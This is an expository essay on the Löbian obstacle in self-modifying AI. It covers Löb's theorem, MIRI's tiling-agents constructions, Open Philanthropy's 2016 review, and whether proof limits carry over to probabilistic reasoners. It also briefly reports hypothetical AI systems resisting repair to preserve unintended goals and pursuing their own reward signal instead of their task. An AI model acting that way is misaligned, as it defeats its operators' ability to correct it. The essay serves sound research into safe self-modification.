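# Whether the limits of formal proof in self-modifying AI also bind practical reasoners

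## The question and the concepts it needs

Some programs can replace themselves with new versions, and many researchers expect advanced AI systems to do so with little human help. Such a program needs a way to judge a replacement before handing over control, and one strict way is to require a mathematical proof that the replacement is safe. But a theorem from 1955 implies that, in the simplest formal models, a program that acts only on what it can prove cannot approve a replacement that reasons as strongly as it does. Since 2013, researchers have disputed whether a similar limit also applies to systems that reason well without relying on proof.

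Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install an arbitrary updated version of itself. It cannot establish that an update is safe by simulating it in full, because a machine in use for years will meet more situations than anyone could simulate beforehand, so it requires a proof. This is manageable if the update leaves the installation mechanism unchanged. Engineers verify once that the mechanism accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, and a mechanical comparison then confirms that the new version contains the same mechanism. An update that changes the mechanism is harder to verify, because the current version needs grounds to conclude that every version installed after the new one will also leave the file intact, though none of those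 later versions exists yet.

### Proofs, agents and successors

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The machine checks each line against the axioms and rules, so it does not need to understand the subject.

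Passing the check shows only that the proof follows the rules. It guarantees a true conclusion only if the system has *soundness*, the property that everything it proves is true. If we add the false axiom 0 = 1 to arithmetic, a checker will pass a proof that the update never touches the file and another proof that it does.

A *proof-based agent* takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a plain version. A fallback rule names a default action for each situation, such as keeping the present code. A suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody has to trust, proposes something better and attaches a proof. A verifier checks the proof. Write o for what the agent has observed, a for the proposed action and f(o) for the fallback action. The proof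 must then establish, in some formal system T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where EU is expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the proof passes, the agent does a; otherwise it does f(o). The agent never has to calculate either side of the inequality. It needs only a definition of EU that T can express, which is why proof looks attractive for cases too large to simulate. As long as T is sound, the agent does at least as well as the fallback, however bad the suggester's ideas are.

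A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, or the later version of an agent that has changed itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat installing a successor as an action like any other. They treat leaving the code alone the same way, since the present program must also predict how the unchanged program will behave at the next step.

A parent often cannot predict in detail what its successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that a parent able to work out what a smarter successor would do in every scenario would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to approve the design on more abstract grounds, as human engineers have done. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers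 did not know what moves it would make, but they trusted it to play to win because they understood how it searched for moves.

A parent that approves its successor on abstract grounds is trusting the way the successor reasons. When both act on proofs, the obvious way to justify that trust is for the parent to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove this about a system as strong as itself. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

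### Reasoning without proof

Most practical reasoning is probabilistic. A *probabilistic reasoner* holds claims with degrees of confidence and can lower that confidence on new evidence. An engineer who has watched an update run on a thousand machines without touching the file might put the chance that it is safe at 99 percent, and would lower that figure after a single bad report. In a formal system, by contrast, adding axioms can produce new theorems but never removes existing ones.

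*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out. Someone who has the complete blueprint may still be unsure, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of each hypothesis they consider.

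An outside academic gave a purer example in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Traditional Bayesian analysis gives the claim that this digit is 7 a probability of either zero or one, because computation alone would determine the answer. A more useful theory would give the claim a probability of roughly 1/10 and still make the probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1.

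A program evaluating an update can have access to every line of the new code and still be unable to predict what the code will do.

### Why anyone wanted proofs

The case for proof starts from changes that may be impossible to reverse. Companies install software updates after testing them and roll back the bad ones. But if an update damages the part of an AI system that represents its goals, the new version pursues the damaged goals and also decides on the next update. Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents have, by default, an incentive to preserve their preferences, even ones their programmers never intended, so a capable enough system might resist repair.

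They also doubt that testing alone would catch such faults. Their example is an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, so tests on such a board would have given no warning of it.

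A proof gives another kind of assurance. In the post announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the first long paper on the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that proofs are "as strong as their axioms". If the axioms are true, each step in a long chain of proved steps adds no new chance of error, whereas a statistical test leaves some. Yudkowsky proposed something like proof only for certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development, and noted that these changes would at first take place inside a computer chip, where events are close to deterministic. Engineers already often use formal methods for software that must almost never fail, such as autopilots.

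A proof covers only what its author specified. Proving that an update leaves one file intact does not show that other files are safe, and a proof about code does not rule out errors from a faulty memory chip. One line is enough to state the safety property for an operating system and a file, but when Soares and Fallenstein were writing, nobody yet knew how to state it for a system with broad goals in the world. They list this as a separate research problem.

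### The 2016 review

Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer science research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The sharpest wording of the dispute about the work's relevance came from Open Philanthropy's decision about how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker run jointly by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, found the research unusually hard to assess, partly because it didn't fit any established academic field.

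Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which uses a working theorem prover to implement a way for one version of a system to rely on proofs about the next. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that existed in writing, and MIRI presented the unwritten one in person. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied outside reviews, but only one of the eight reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, because few people had the background for it. Separately, the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

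Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared with other research the funder might support. It called this second judgement particularly tentative. It granted MIRI $500,000, after considering and rejecting $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment and MIRI's early work describing how an AI system's goals could diverge from human values. MIRI (2016) announced the grant, described the reviews as "generally negative" and said the criticisms were in general reasonable.

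The review form asked advisers how MIRI connected each paper with the risks of AI. One anonymous adviser, a sceptic summarising MIRI's view of the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, wrote that MIRI expected the most natural approaches to robust reasoning to resemble logical reasoning so closely that whatever stands in the way of proofs would also hold back "practical robust reasoners". This is the *carry-over claim*, that what obstructs proofs about self-modification will also obstruct practical robust reasoners. A *robust reasoner* is a system whose conclusions stay reliable in new situations and under changes to itself, whether or not it uses proofs.

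The adviser gave two reasons for doubt. Such problems would probably not affect probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the same sorts of evidence humans use, and the recent history of AI made it unlikely that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical systems in such a principled way. The adviser still considered the question open, and thought that anyone who considered it closed had probably not engaged seriously with the argument in favour. The other adviser who reviewed the paper expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not depend on proving theorems, and doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic was very relevant to them.

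Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, objected in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the adviser's sentence "doesn't quite capture the thought process" behind the research, though he agreed with most of the doubts. However, MIRI had already come close to making the claim in print. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda states that many of the logical obstacles "carry over into early probabilistic logics". This statement is about particular mathematical systems, so it is much narrower than a claim about practical reasoners in general.

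### Three questions that are easy to run together

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems, so it does not cover a program that installs an update because it is 99 percent confident in it. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies this. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about the environment through formal logic "not a realistic assumption", and the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But Fallenstein and Soares think it likely that self-improving systems will use some form of formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code, and the theorem might apply directly to the part of the system that does this.

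The carry-over claim is that a *similar* difficulty arises in systems outside the theorem's terms. Supporting it requires either showing the difficulty in a reasoner that works with probabilities or giving a reason to expect it there. Observing that practical systems do not run on proofs is not enough to reject the claim, and the second adviser's remark about heuristic reasoners does little more than that. The first adviser's point about human-like evidence is more relevant, because it identifies something that probabilistic reasoners could use in place of a proof.

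A separate question is whether studying the theorem helps anyone build safer systems. The first adviser's answer depended on how the problem was defined. On a narrow definition, Fallenstein and Kumar had a very promising approach to an obstruction that the adviser did not believe was real. The adviser thought the obstruction was real if the problem was defined broadly, as AI systems helping to build other AI systems, but did not consider the paper a productive step towards removing it. The same adviser still rated the work about as promising as other safety research proposals, and said it would probably be very relevant if engineers did end up proving strong properties of the AI systems they build. The work could therefore be relevant even if the carry-over claim is false. The paper's outside reviewer called its results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of self-updating software,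 but noted that the paper did not test them on an actual self-updating program.

The objection about usefulness predates the review. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post argued that the proof-based model might be one of about 10^10 equally likely models of future AI, in which case work on it would almost certainly come to nothing. In the post, Yudkowsky had offered the modest defence that "every line of investigation has to start somewhere". Open Philanthropy also judged the work's usefulness against that of other research it could fund, so the size of the grant is weak evidence about whether the carry-over claim is true.

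## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust an equal

The Löbian obstacle follows from two theorems about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a whole number can encode it, and checking the proof becomes a calculation on that number. A system that contains arithmetic can therefore express claims about what it proves.

Let T be a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Write □A for the sentence "some number encodes a proof of A in T", and ⊥ for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. For a single sentence A, soundness is then the claim

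□A → A,

meaning that if T proves A, then A is true.

*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (1931) covers the case where A is ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ means that T does not prove ⊥, or that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent T cannot prove this. *Löb's theorem* covers every sentence A, and states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that Peano arithmetic proves only truths about the whole numbers, yet it can prove □A → A only in the trivial case where it already proves A.

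Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* traces T's inability to prove even this modest claim to the words "some number". The axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but also for larger structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers greater than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, a nonstandard number can count as the code of a proof with infinitely many steps. That is not a real proof and guarantees nothing about A, but T's axioms cannot rule it out.

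### A proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about □, known as the *derivability conditions*. Löb formulated them to replace more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays had introduced in 1939.

- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. (T can carry out the check of any finished proof.)
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (A proof of A → B, joined to a proof of A, gives a proof of B.)
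- D3. T proves □A → □□A. (T can prove that its own finished proofs pass the check.)

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. By a method of Gödel's, there is for any A a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → A).

In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then A". Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
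3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, by assumption.
8. □L → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because L is equivalent to line 8.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence A. The proof first uses the soundness claim at line 7, and four lines later A is a theorem. Replacing A with ⊥ gives Gödel's theorem, because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, wrote a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked every step.

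### A parent, a successor and two actions

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to a parent and a successor that both act on proofs in T. Write Good(a) for "action a would meet the goal". The successor takes an action a only after finding a proof of Good(a). The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that

if the successor takes a, then □Good(a).

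To approve the successor, it needs to prove that

if the successor takes a, then Good(a).

The missing step is □Good(a) → Good(a). The parent cannot predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this step for every available action.

Suppose the successor to the operating system that must never lose a certain file has two possible actions. *Archive* copies the file to a second disc, and *wipe* erases the disc that holds the file. If T proves the missing step for both actions, then it proves □Good(wipe) → Good(wipe), and by Löb's theorem it also proves Good(wipe). The parent acts on whatever it can prove good, so it may now wipe the disc itself. If T can also derive from the erase command that wiping destroys the file, it proves a contradiction and therefore every sentence.

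A sound T therefore does not prove the missing step for *wipe*. It may prove the step for *archive*, but the parent would first have to go through the copying routine and prove Good(archive) directly. The step □Good(archive) → Good(archive) would then follow trivially, and the parent would learn nothing new from the successor's proof.

The parent also cannot prove that the successor will never choose *wipe*. To do so, it would have to prove that T contains no proof of Good(wipe). An inconsistent T would prove everything, including Good(wipe), so proving that Good(wipe) has no proof would also prove that T is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out. The parent can therefore know that wiping the disc is bad and still be unable to prove that a successor with exactly its own standards won't do it.

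The obstacle arises when the parent must approve the successor's conclusions before seeing the proofs. If the successor hands over a proof, the parent can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how wasteful this checking can be. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the one sentence the machine needs proved before it may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly and that the check will succeed, but it still has to run the whole check. The machine can have the same trouble with its own reasoning, because there may be a short proof that a certain proof exists when that proof is too long for any machine to write down.

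### Why trust steps down

A parent can approve a successor that uses a *weaker* system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the claim that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the claim that T₁ is sound, and so on. If T₀ is sound, all of these systems are. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that a T₄ agent's conclusions are true, so it can approve that agent as its successor. The T₄ agent can approve a T₃ agent in the same way, but the fifth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor.

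An infinitely tall stack does not remove the limit. A system that can prove the soundness of T₀, T₁, T₂ and every later finite level can approve a successor at any of those levels, but it has to choose one, and only finitely many levels lie below it. Logicians also define levels beyond the first infinite one, but any sequence that keeps descending through them still ends after finitely many steps.

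Each step down to a weaker successor also removes some reasoning ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. Peano arithmetic can prove that the player always wins eventually against a hydra of any particular height, but it cannot prove the general statement that this holds for all heights. Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound can prove the general statement, by showing that a proof exists for each height and concluding that the player wins at each height. A successor one level down, which has only Peano arithmetic, cannot prove it.

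Logicians already knew all of this. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that Turing and Feferman had studied such towers of systems, and that the proof assistant Nuprl has a rule for inferring a statement from the fact that it is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

The Open Philanthropy adviser who expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners thought a finite stack was an easy solution, since designers can add as many levels as they like. The adviser also suggested a modular design, in which an agent improves some of its components as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied, without giving details, that MIRI had tried a modular approach and "quickly found that it doesn't help with this problem". One likely reason is that modularity helps with components such as a new sorting routine or memory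 manager, which a parent can often verify without any claim about the soundness of T, but not with the component that judges proofs, where the difficulty lies.

Soares conceded more about finite stacks. He wrote that they "help in a sense", and that MIRI was not imagining arithmetical agents that it wanted to run but was unwilling to give a large finite amount of self-trust. He saw the obstacle as a sign that the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and he wanted to use it to find out why. The adviser's suggestion therefore works as engineering, since a stack of a billion levels is about as easy to define as a stack of ten, and few systems will need to change their proof checker a billion times. But a finite stack does not settle whether the obstacle reveals a gap that also matters for other kinds of reasoners.

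### Sequences with no last generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of systems in which each contains the claim that the next is sound. The first agent uses T₀, its successor T₁, the next T₂ and so on. No system directly contains a claim about its own soundness, but T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a T₀ proof into a T₁ proof. Since T₀ already contains the claim that what T₁ proves is true, it can prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

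The repair adds a condition to each claim, so the axiom in system number n becomes "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then the next system is sound". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than arithmetic. An agent can check the condition for any particular n by calculation, so every agent can approve the next. T₀ can't prove the condition for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, and without that proof the argument that raised every index fails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the resulting systems are consistent and that none is weaker than the starting system.

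But T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician accepts that conclusion, but an agent that acts on whatever it proves would have to act on it.

Parametric polymorphism, the other construction in *Tiling Agents*, lets every generation use the same system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose each agent must prove that its action is safe for κ steps. The parent can conclude from the successor's proof only that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent's own action adds one step, making κ in total, so the parent meets the same standard as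 the successor.

The construction is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect, and if it holds when κ is n, it also holds when κ is n + 1. So κ could be any number, and someone outside the system can see that the guarantee extends as far as anyone likes. The agent never learns how far, so each of its proofs has to allow for the possibility that κ is 0 and the guarantee covers nothing. It is also unclear what such a number would mean to an agent making decisions in the world. Weaver called the two constructions clever but said they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

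### Too much trust: the procrastination paradox

A count of safe steps suits a requirement such as "never overwrite the file", which can only fail at a definite step, but not a task that an agent must do *eventually*. Yudkowsky showed in 2013 that such tasks cause a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*, when agents trust their successors without restriction.

Suppose there is a button, and the outcome is worth 1 if anyone ever presses it and 0 otherwise. There is one agent at each time step, without end. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Each also accepts that whatever the next agent proves is true. The first agent reasons as follows:

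- The next agent will press the button unless it proves that a later agent will press it.
- If it proves this, the conclusion is true.
- Either way, someone will press the button after me.
- So I don't need to press it.

The second agent can reason the same way about the third, and so can every later agent about its successor. Nobody presses the button, although each agent has a proof that somebody will. Every agent followed its rules, so the problem is that the rules allowed too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares present this paradox and the Löbian obstacle as the two ways naive designs fail in their model. An agent that trusts its successors too much can put off an important task forever, while one that trusts them too little cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

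Some readers have found the example hard to take seriously because it depends on an infinite future. With a known deadline, the last agent has nobody to defer to and presses the button. The usual reply is that people see at once that somebody has to press it, even if time never ends, so a formal model that misses this leaves out part of how people reason. This is a reasonable criticism of the model but a weaker warning about machines. A fixed last step removes both difficulties, because a finite stack then has enough levels to reach it. The combined problem arises only for designers who want trust to last indefinitely and also want the agent to finish its work.

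### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar tested how much of this would hold in real software. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), in which statements can generalise over functions and properties as well as individual objects. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they took on the project because few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein thought theory alone might give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay.

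The project needs two copies of the logic. *Outer HOL* is the logic that the program runs, and *inner HOL* is a description of the same logic, written as objects that outer HOL can reason about. Kumar and three colleagues had already proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is an interpretation of the symbols that makes the axioms true. This result alone does not prove the outer statement, because the inner symbol for "file" might refer to something else in a given model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement and builds a model in which each inner term has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. It starts from the smallest parts of the statement and proves at each stage that the meanings match. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines of proof script.

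For almost any chosen statement φ, the program then produces a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption, in this case that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. Such a cardinal is an uncountably infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it does not follow from the usual axioms of set theory.

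The proofs in inner HOL may not use the assumption, so the trusted system is again one level weaker. Repeating the construction gives a finite stack, in which someone who assumes n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals can accept proofs that assume n of them. To go beyond a fixed number of levels, Fallenstein and Kumar used *model polymorphism*, which works similarly to the unspecified κ.

Write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Write LC(t) for the assumption of t nested inaccessible cardinals. The first version, v₀, installs a candidate v only if it comes with a proof that

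for every t, LC(t) → Safe(t, v).

The program proves that if such a proof exists, then

for every t, LC(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

This is weaker by one cardinal. But v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it can install is safe for t updates and engineers have checked everything in v₀ except its replacement mechanism. Therefore LC(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀). The assumption needs one more cardinal, but the conclusion covers one more update, so v₀ satisfies the same condition that it requires of v. Version v can reuse the argument for its own replacements, even if it has changed the replacement mechanism.

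Someone still has to accept LC(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a stronger assumption, the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, is enough to construct a model in which LC(t) holds for every t, and that set theorists make this assumption fairly often. The engineers who trust v₀ would be relying on a claim about infinite sets that no test of the software could check. The claim may well be true, and it is easier to accept than a theorem that ZF is inconsistent, but it is a strong assumption to make in order to protect one file.

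The work was still only a demonstration of a method. Its most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's type variables, which let one statement cover many kinds of object. The outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had formalised a proof system inside HOL but apparently had not built a working proof checker there, which a self-updating program would need. Soares agreed. He reported in 2016 that the follow-on project, which Kumar led with support from the Future of Life Institute, was going slowly because HOL itself needed further development. He added that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI systems out of reflective theorem provers, but wanted to vet the idea by writing it as code and to encourage researchers in program verification to build tools for self-modifying systems.

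### Changing the rule for acting

Another group of workarounds keeps the strength of the system the same but relaxes the conditions under which an agent may act. In the most conservative of these, the parent checks only that the successor will accept nothing the parent would have rejected, and no longer checks whether the successor's conclusions are true. The theorem prover Milawa works this way. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, a user can replace Milawa's whole proof checker after proving that every sentence the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. The new checker is then as trustworthy as the original, but a chain of such replacements can never prove anything the first checker could not, however much faster the checkers become.

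An agent could also accept a proof that A is *provable* wherever it would accept a proof of A. Weaver shows that this deals with the theorem-proving assistant and with the proof that is too long to write down. It fails when the agent can prove only "either A is true or A is provable", which should be enough, because the rule covers only proofs of A and proofs that A is provable. Ignoring every mention of provability is worse, because it can turn a theorem into a falsehood. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the two mentions of proof, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

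The designers also cannot simply let permission refer to itself. Suppose an action passes if it is good or if the agent can prove that it passes. For any action, T then proves "if it is provable that this action passes, it passes". By Löb's theorem, T proves that the action passes, so the rule approves every action, including both *archive* and *wipe*.

Weaver's own solution replaces truth with *assertibility*, roughly the right to assert a sentence because it is perfectly justified. He adds a predicate for assertibility to arithmetic, along with axioms. If A holds, then A is assertible, and if A → B and A are both assertible, so is B. The system omits the familiar principles that whatever is assertible is true and that every sentence is either assertible or not. With either principle added, a sentence stating that it is not itself assertible would lead to a contradiction.

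With these restrictions, the system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. Each axiom is assertible, and each step in a proof preserves assertibility, so the last line is assertible too. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never proves that its theorems are true. Weaver then adds the rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. He also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system will never prove a false arithmetical sentence or prove that one is assertible, so the rule does not permit actions based on such sentences.

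This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems, but Weaver acknowledged that it does not solve the main problem in *Tiling Agents*, where the parent gives its successor the power to act. The parent must then affirm every judgement the successor might make, not just one it has already reported. Weaver first suggested forbidding the successor from acting, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also suggested giving each agent a constant, κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the next and so on, with each constant one more than the next. An agent with constant κ acts if it can prove that the action makes it assertible, κ times over, that the goal will be met. Every agent can then approve its successor, and all of them use the same formal system. But the constants cannot be ordinary whole numbers, because those cannot go down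 by one forever. Weaver thought the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it, was unlikely to have a standard solution.

### Trust outside the logic

In Weaver's scheme, the designers write a rule that has the agent act on assertible sentences, and the agent never proves that doing so is right. Why not do the same with soundness, and let the agent rely on valid proofs without having to prove that they are reliable?

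This view has some merit. No formal system can prove that its own symbols match the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without logical error and still be wrong about what its opponent can do, and no proof from its rules can settle whether its symbols match the board. People also rely on their reasoning without having proved it sound. On this view, an agent that already treats proofs in T as reliable guides to action has no reason to treat a proof differently because a successor found it. Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove, but not what it can rely on.

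The difficulty arises in writing down how the agent decides. If it uses the soundness of T as a premise when it approves a successor, it is reasoning in a stronger system, T plus the soundness of T. It can then approve successors that use T alone, but not successors that use the same premise, so each successor must use a weaker system than its parent, as before. If both agents may act only on proofs in T, the parent cannot justify handing over control, because the justification needs the extra premise. And if the parent's trust is not a premise, the parent is deciding whether to approve the successor on some basis other than proof.

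Defenders of the proposal can accept that last possibility and argue that the obstacle shows only that an agent should not treat proof as decisive. They can say it should start with less than full confidence in its reasoning, test that reasoning against the world and adjust when it fails. This reply resembles the first Open Philanthropy adviser's point about the evidence people use. But it gives up the proof-based agent, and it still needs a rule for how much confidence, based on what evidence, is enough to hand control to a successor that will face untested situations.

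## The argument that limits on proof carry over to other reasoners

According to the carry-over claim, agents outside the terms of Löb's theorem will meet much the same difficulty anyway. The Open Philanthropy adviser put the claim in a single sentence, but its parts are easier to test separately:

1. Advanced AI systems will need robust reasoning, including reasoning about changes to themselves.
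2. Robust reasoning resembles logical reasoning in a certain respect.
3. The Löbian obstacle depends only on that respect.
4. Therefore, advanced AI systems will face the Löbian obstacle or something very like it.

The conclusion follows only if premises 2 and 3 refer to the same respect. MIRI's researchers did not put the argument this way, and Soares rejected the resemblance it relies on, writing that the systems he had in mind need not be like theorem provers "in any stronger sense than humans are". But he and his colleagues gave several weaker arguments that use parts of this one.

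### What advanced systems need

"Need" in the first premise could mean that a system without robust reasoning would not be capable, or that it would not be safe. The difference came up in 2013 in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post about the obstacle.

Nick Beckstead, later a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, asked for a concrete case in which the obstacle would cause a machine to fail. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the paper's results, described an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. To refuse, a proof-based agent must prove that staying alive is worth more than the $10. But if it stays alive, it will act on whatever it proves later, and it cannot prove that those proofs will lead to good actions. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that an AI with this problem could not do even the simplest planning, so anyone who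 built a powerful AI would have had to solve the problem somehow.

Beckstead similarly argued that since evolution produced people who don't seem to be hindered by Löb's theorem, ordinary AI development should produce machines that aren't either. Fallenstein replied that people had to evolve the ability to predict themselves, but not with extremely high reliability. In Fallenstein's example, an AI is about as good at this as people are. About once every 50,000 rewrites, a rewrite goes wrong and the AI starts to pursue its own reward signal instead of its task, so its operators repair it. Eventually it works out how to rewrite itself safely, and after that it keeps whatever goals it has at the time. The operators would then have a very powerful system whose final goals depended on luck. Fallenstein thought this outcome was possible but unlikely.

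People are also weak evidence about deep changes to a mind, because they have never made any. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein said the changes people can make to themselves are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism. It changed how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's core algorithms stayed the same.

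If the first premise is about capability, it works against the conclusion, because any capable system that people build will already have got past the obstacle. The premise is more useful to the argument if it is about safety. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running an entire war would come up with strategies that nobody expected, so people would have to rely on its reasoning. Such a system might be good at running wars and still judge its own replacement badly.

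### Which respect?

Three features of logical reasoning could be the one that practical reasoners share.

One is *monotonic inference*, in which new premises never remove old conclusions. Formal proof works this way, but probabilistic reasoning does not, so on this reading the second premise is false. Yudkowsky noted in the comments on his 2013 post that the design with an untrusted suggester and a verifier fails for agents that maximise expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. A valid proof stays valid whatever the suggester has left out. But suppose the suggester truthfully lists a thousand machines on which an update worked and omits fifty on which it destroyed the file. A verifier that does not allow for omissions will be much too confident in the update. Proof-based agents do not have this problem, so it cannot have carried over from them.

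Another candidate is *self-reference*, the ability to express claims about one's own conclusions. An AI that chooses between future versions of itself must have some form of it, so the second premise is true on this reading. The third is false, because self-reference is harmless unless the system also asserts that its conclusions are true. Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs without becoming inconsistent, and programmers routinely use a compiler to compile its own source code.

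The remaining principle is *general endorsement*, which says that for every claim A, if I conclude A, then A is true. Combined with self-reference and the derivability conditions, it produces the obstacle. But robust reasoners probably don't endorse their conclusions in this form. A good engineer may believe that about 99 in 100 of the designs she approves are safe, but she doesn't believe that all of them are, and she keeps looking for the exceptions.

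This weaker endorsement blocks the proof of Löb's theorem given earlier. Suppose that a reasoner "concludes" a claim when it gives the claim a probability of at least 90 percent. The proof relies on condition D2, by which a reasoner that concludes A → B and concludes A also concludes B. If both have a probability of exactly 90 percent, all that follows is

P(B) ≥ 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8,

which is too low to count as a conclusion. So D2 fails.

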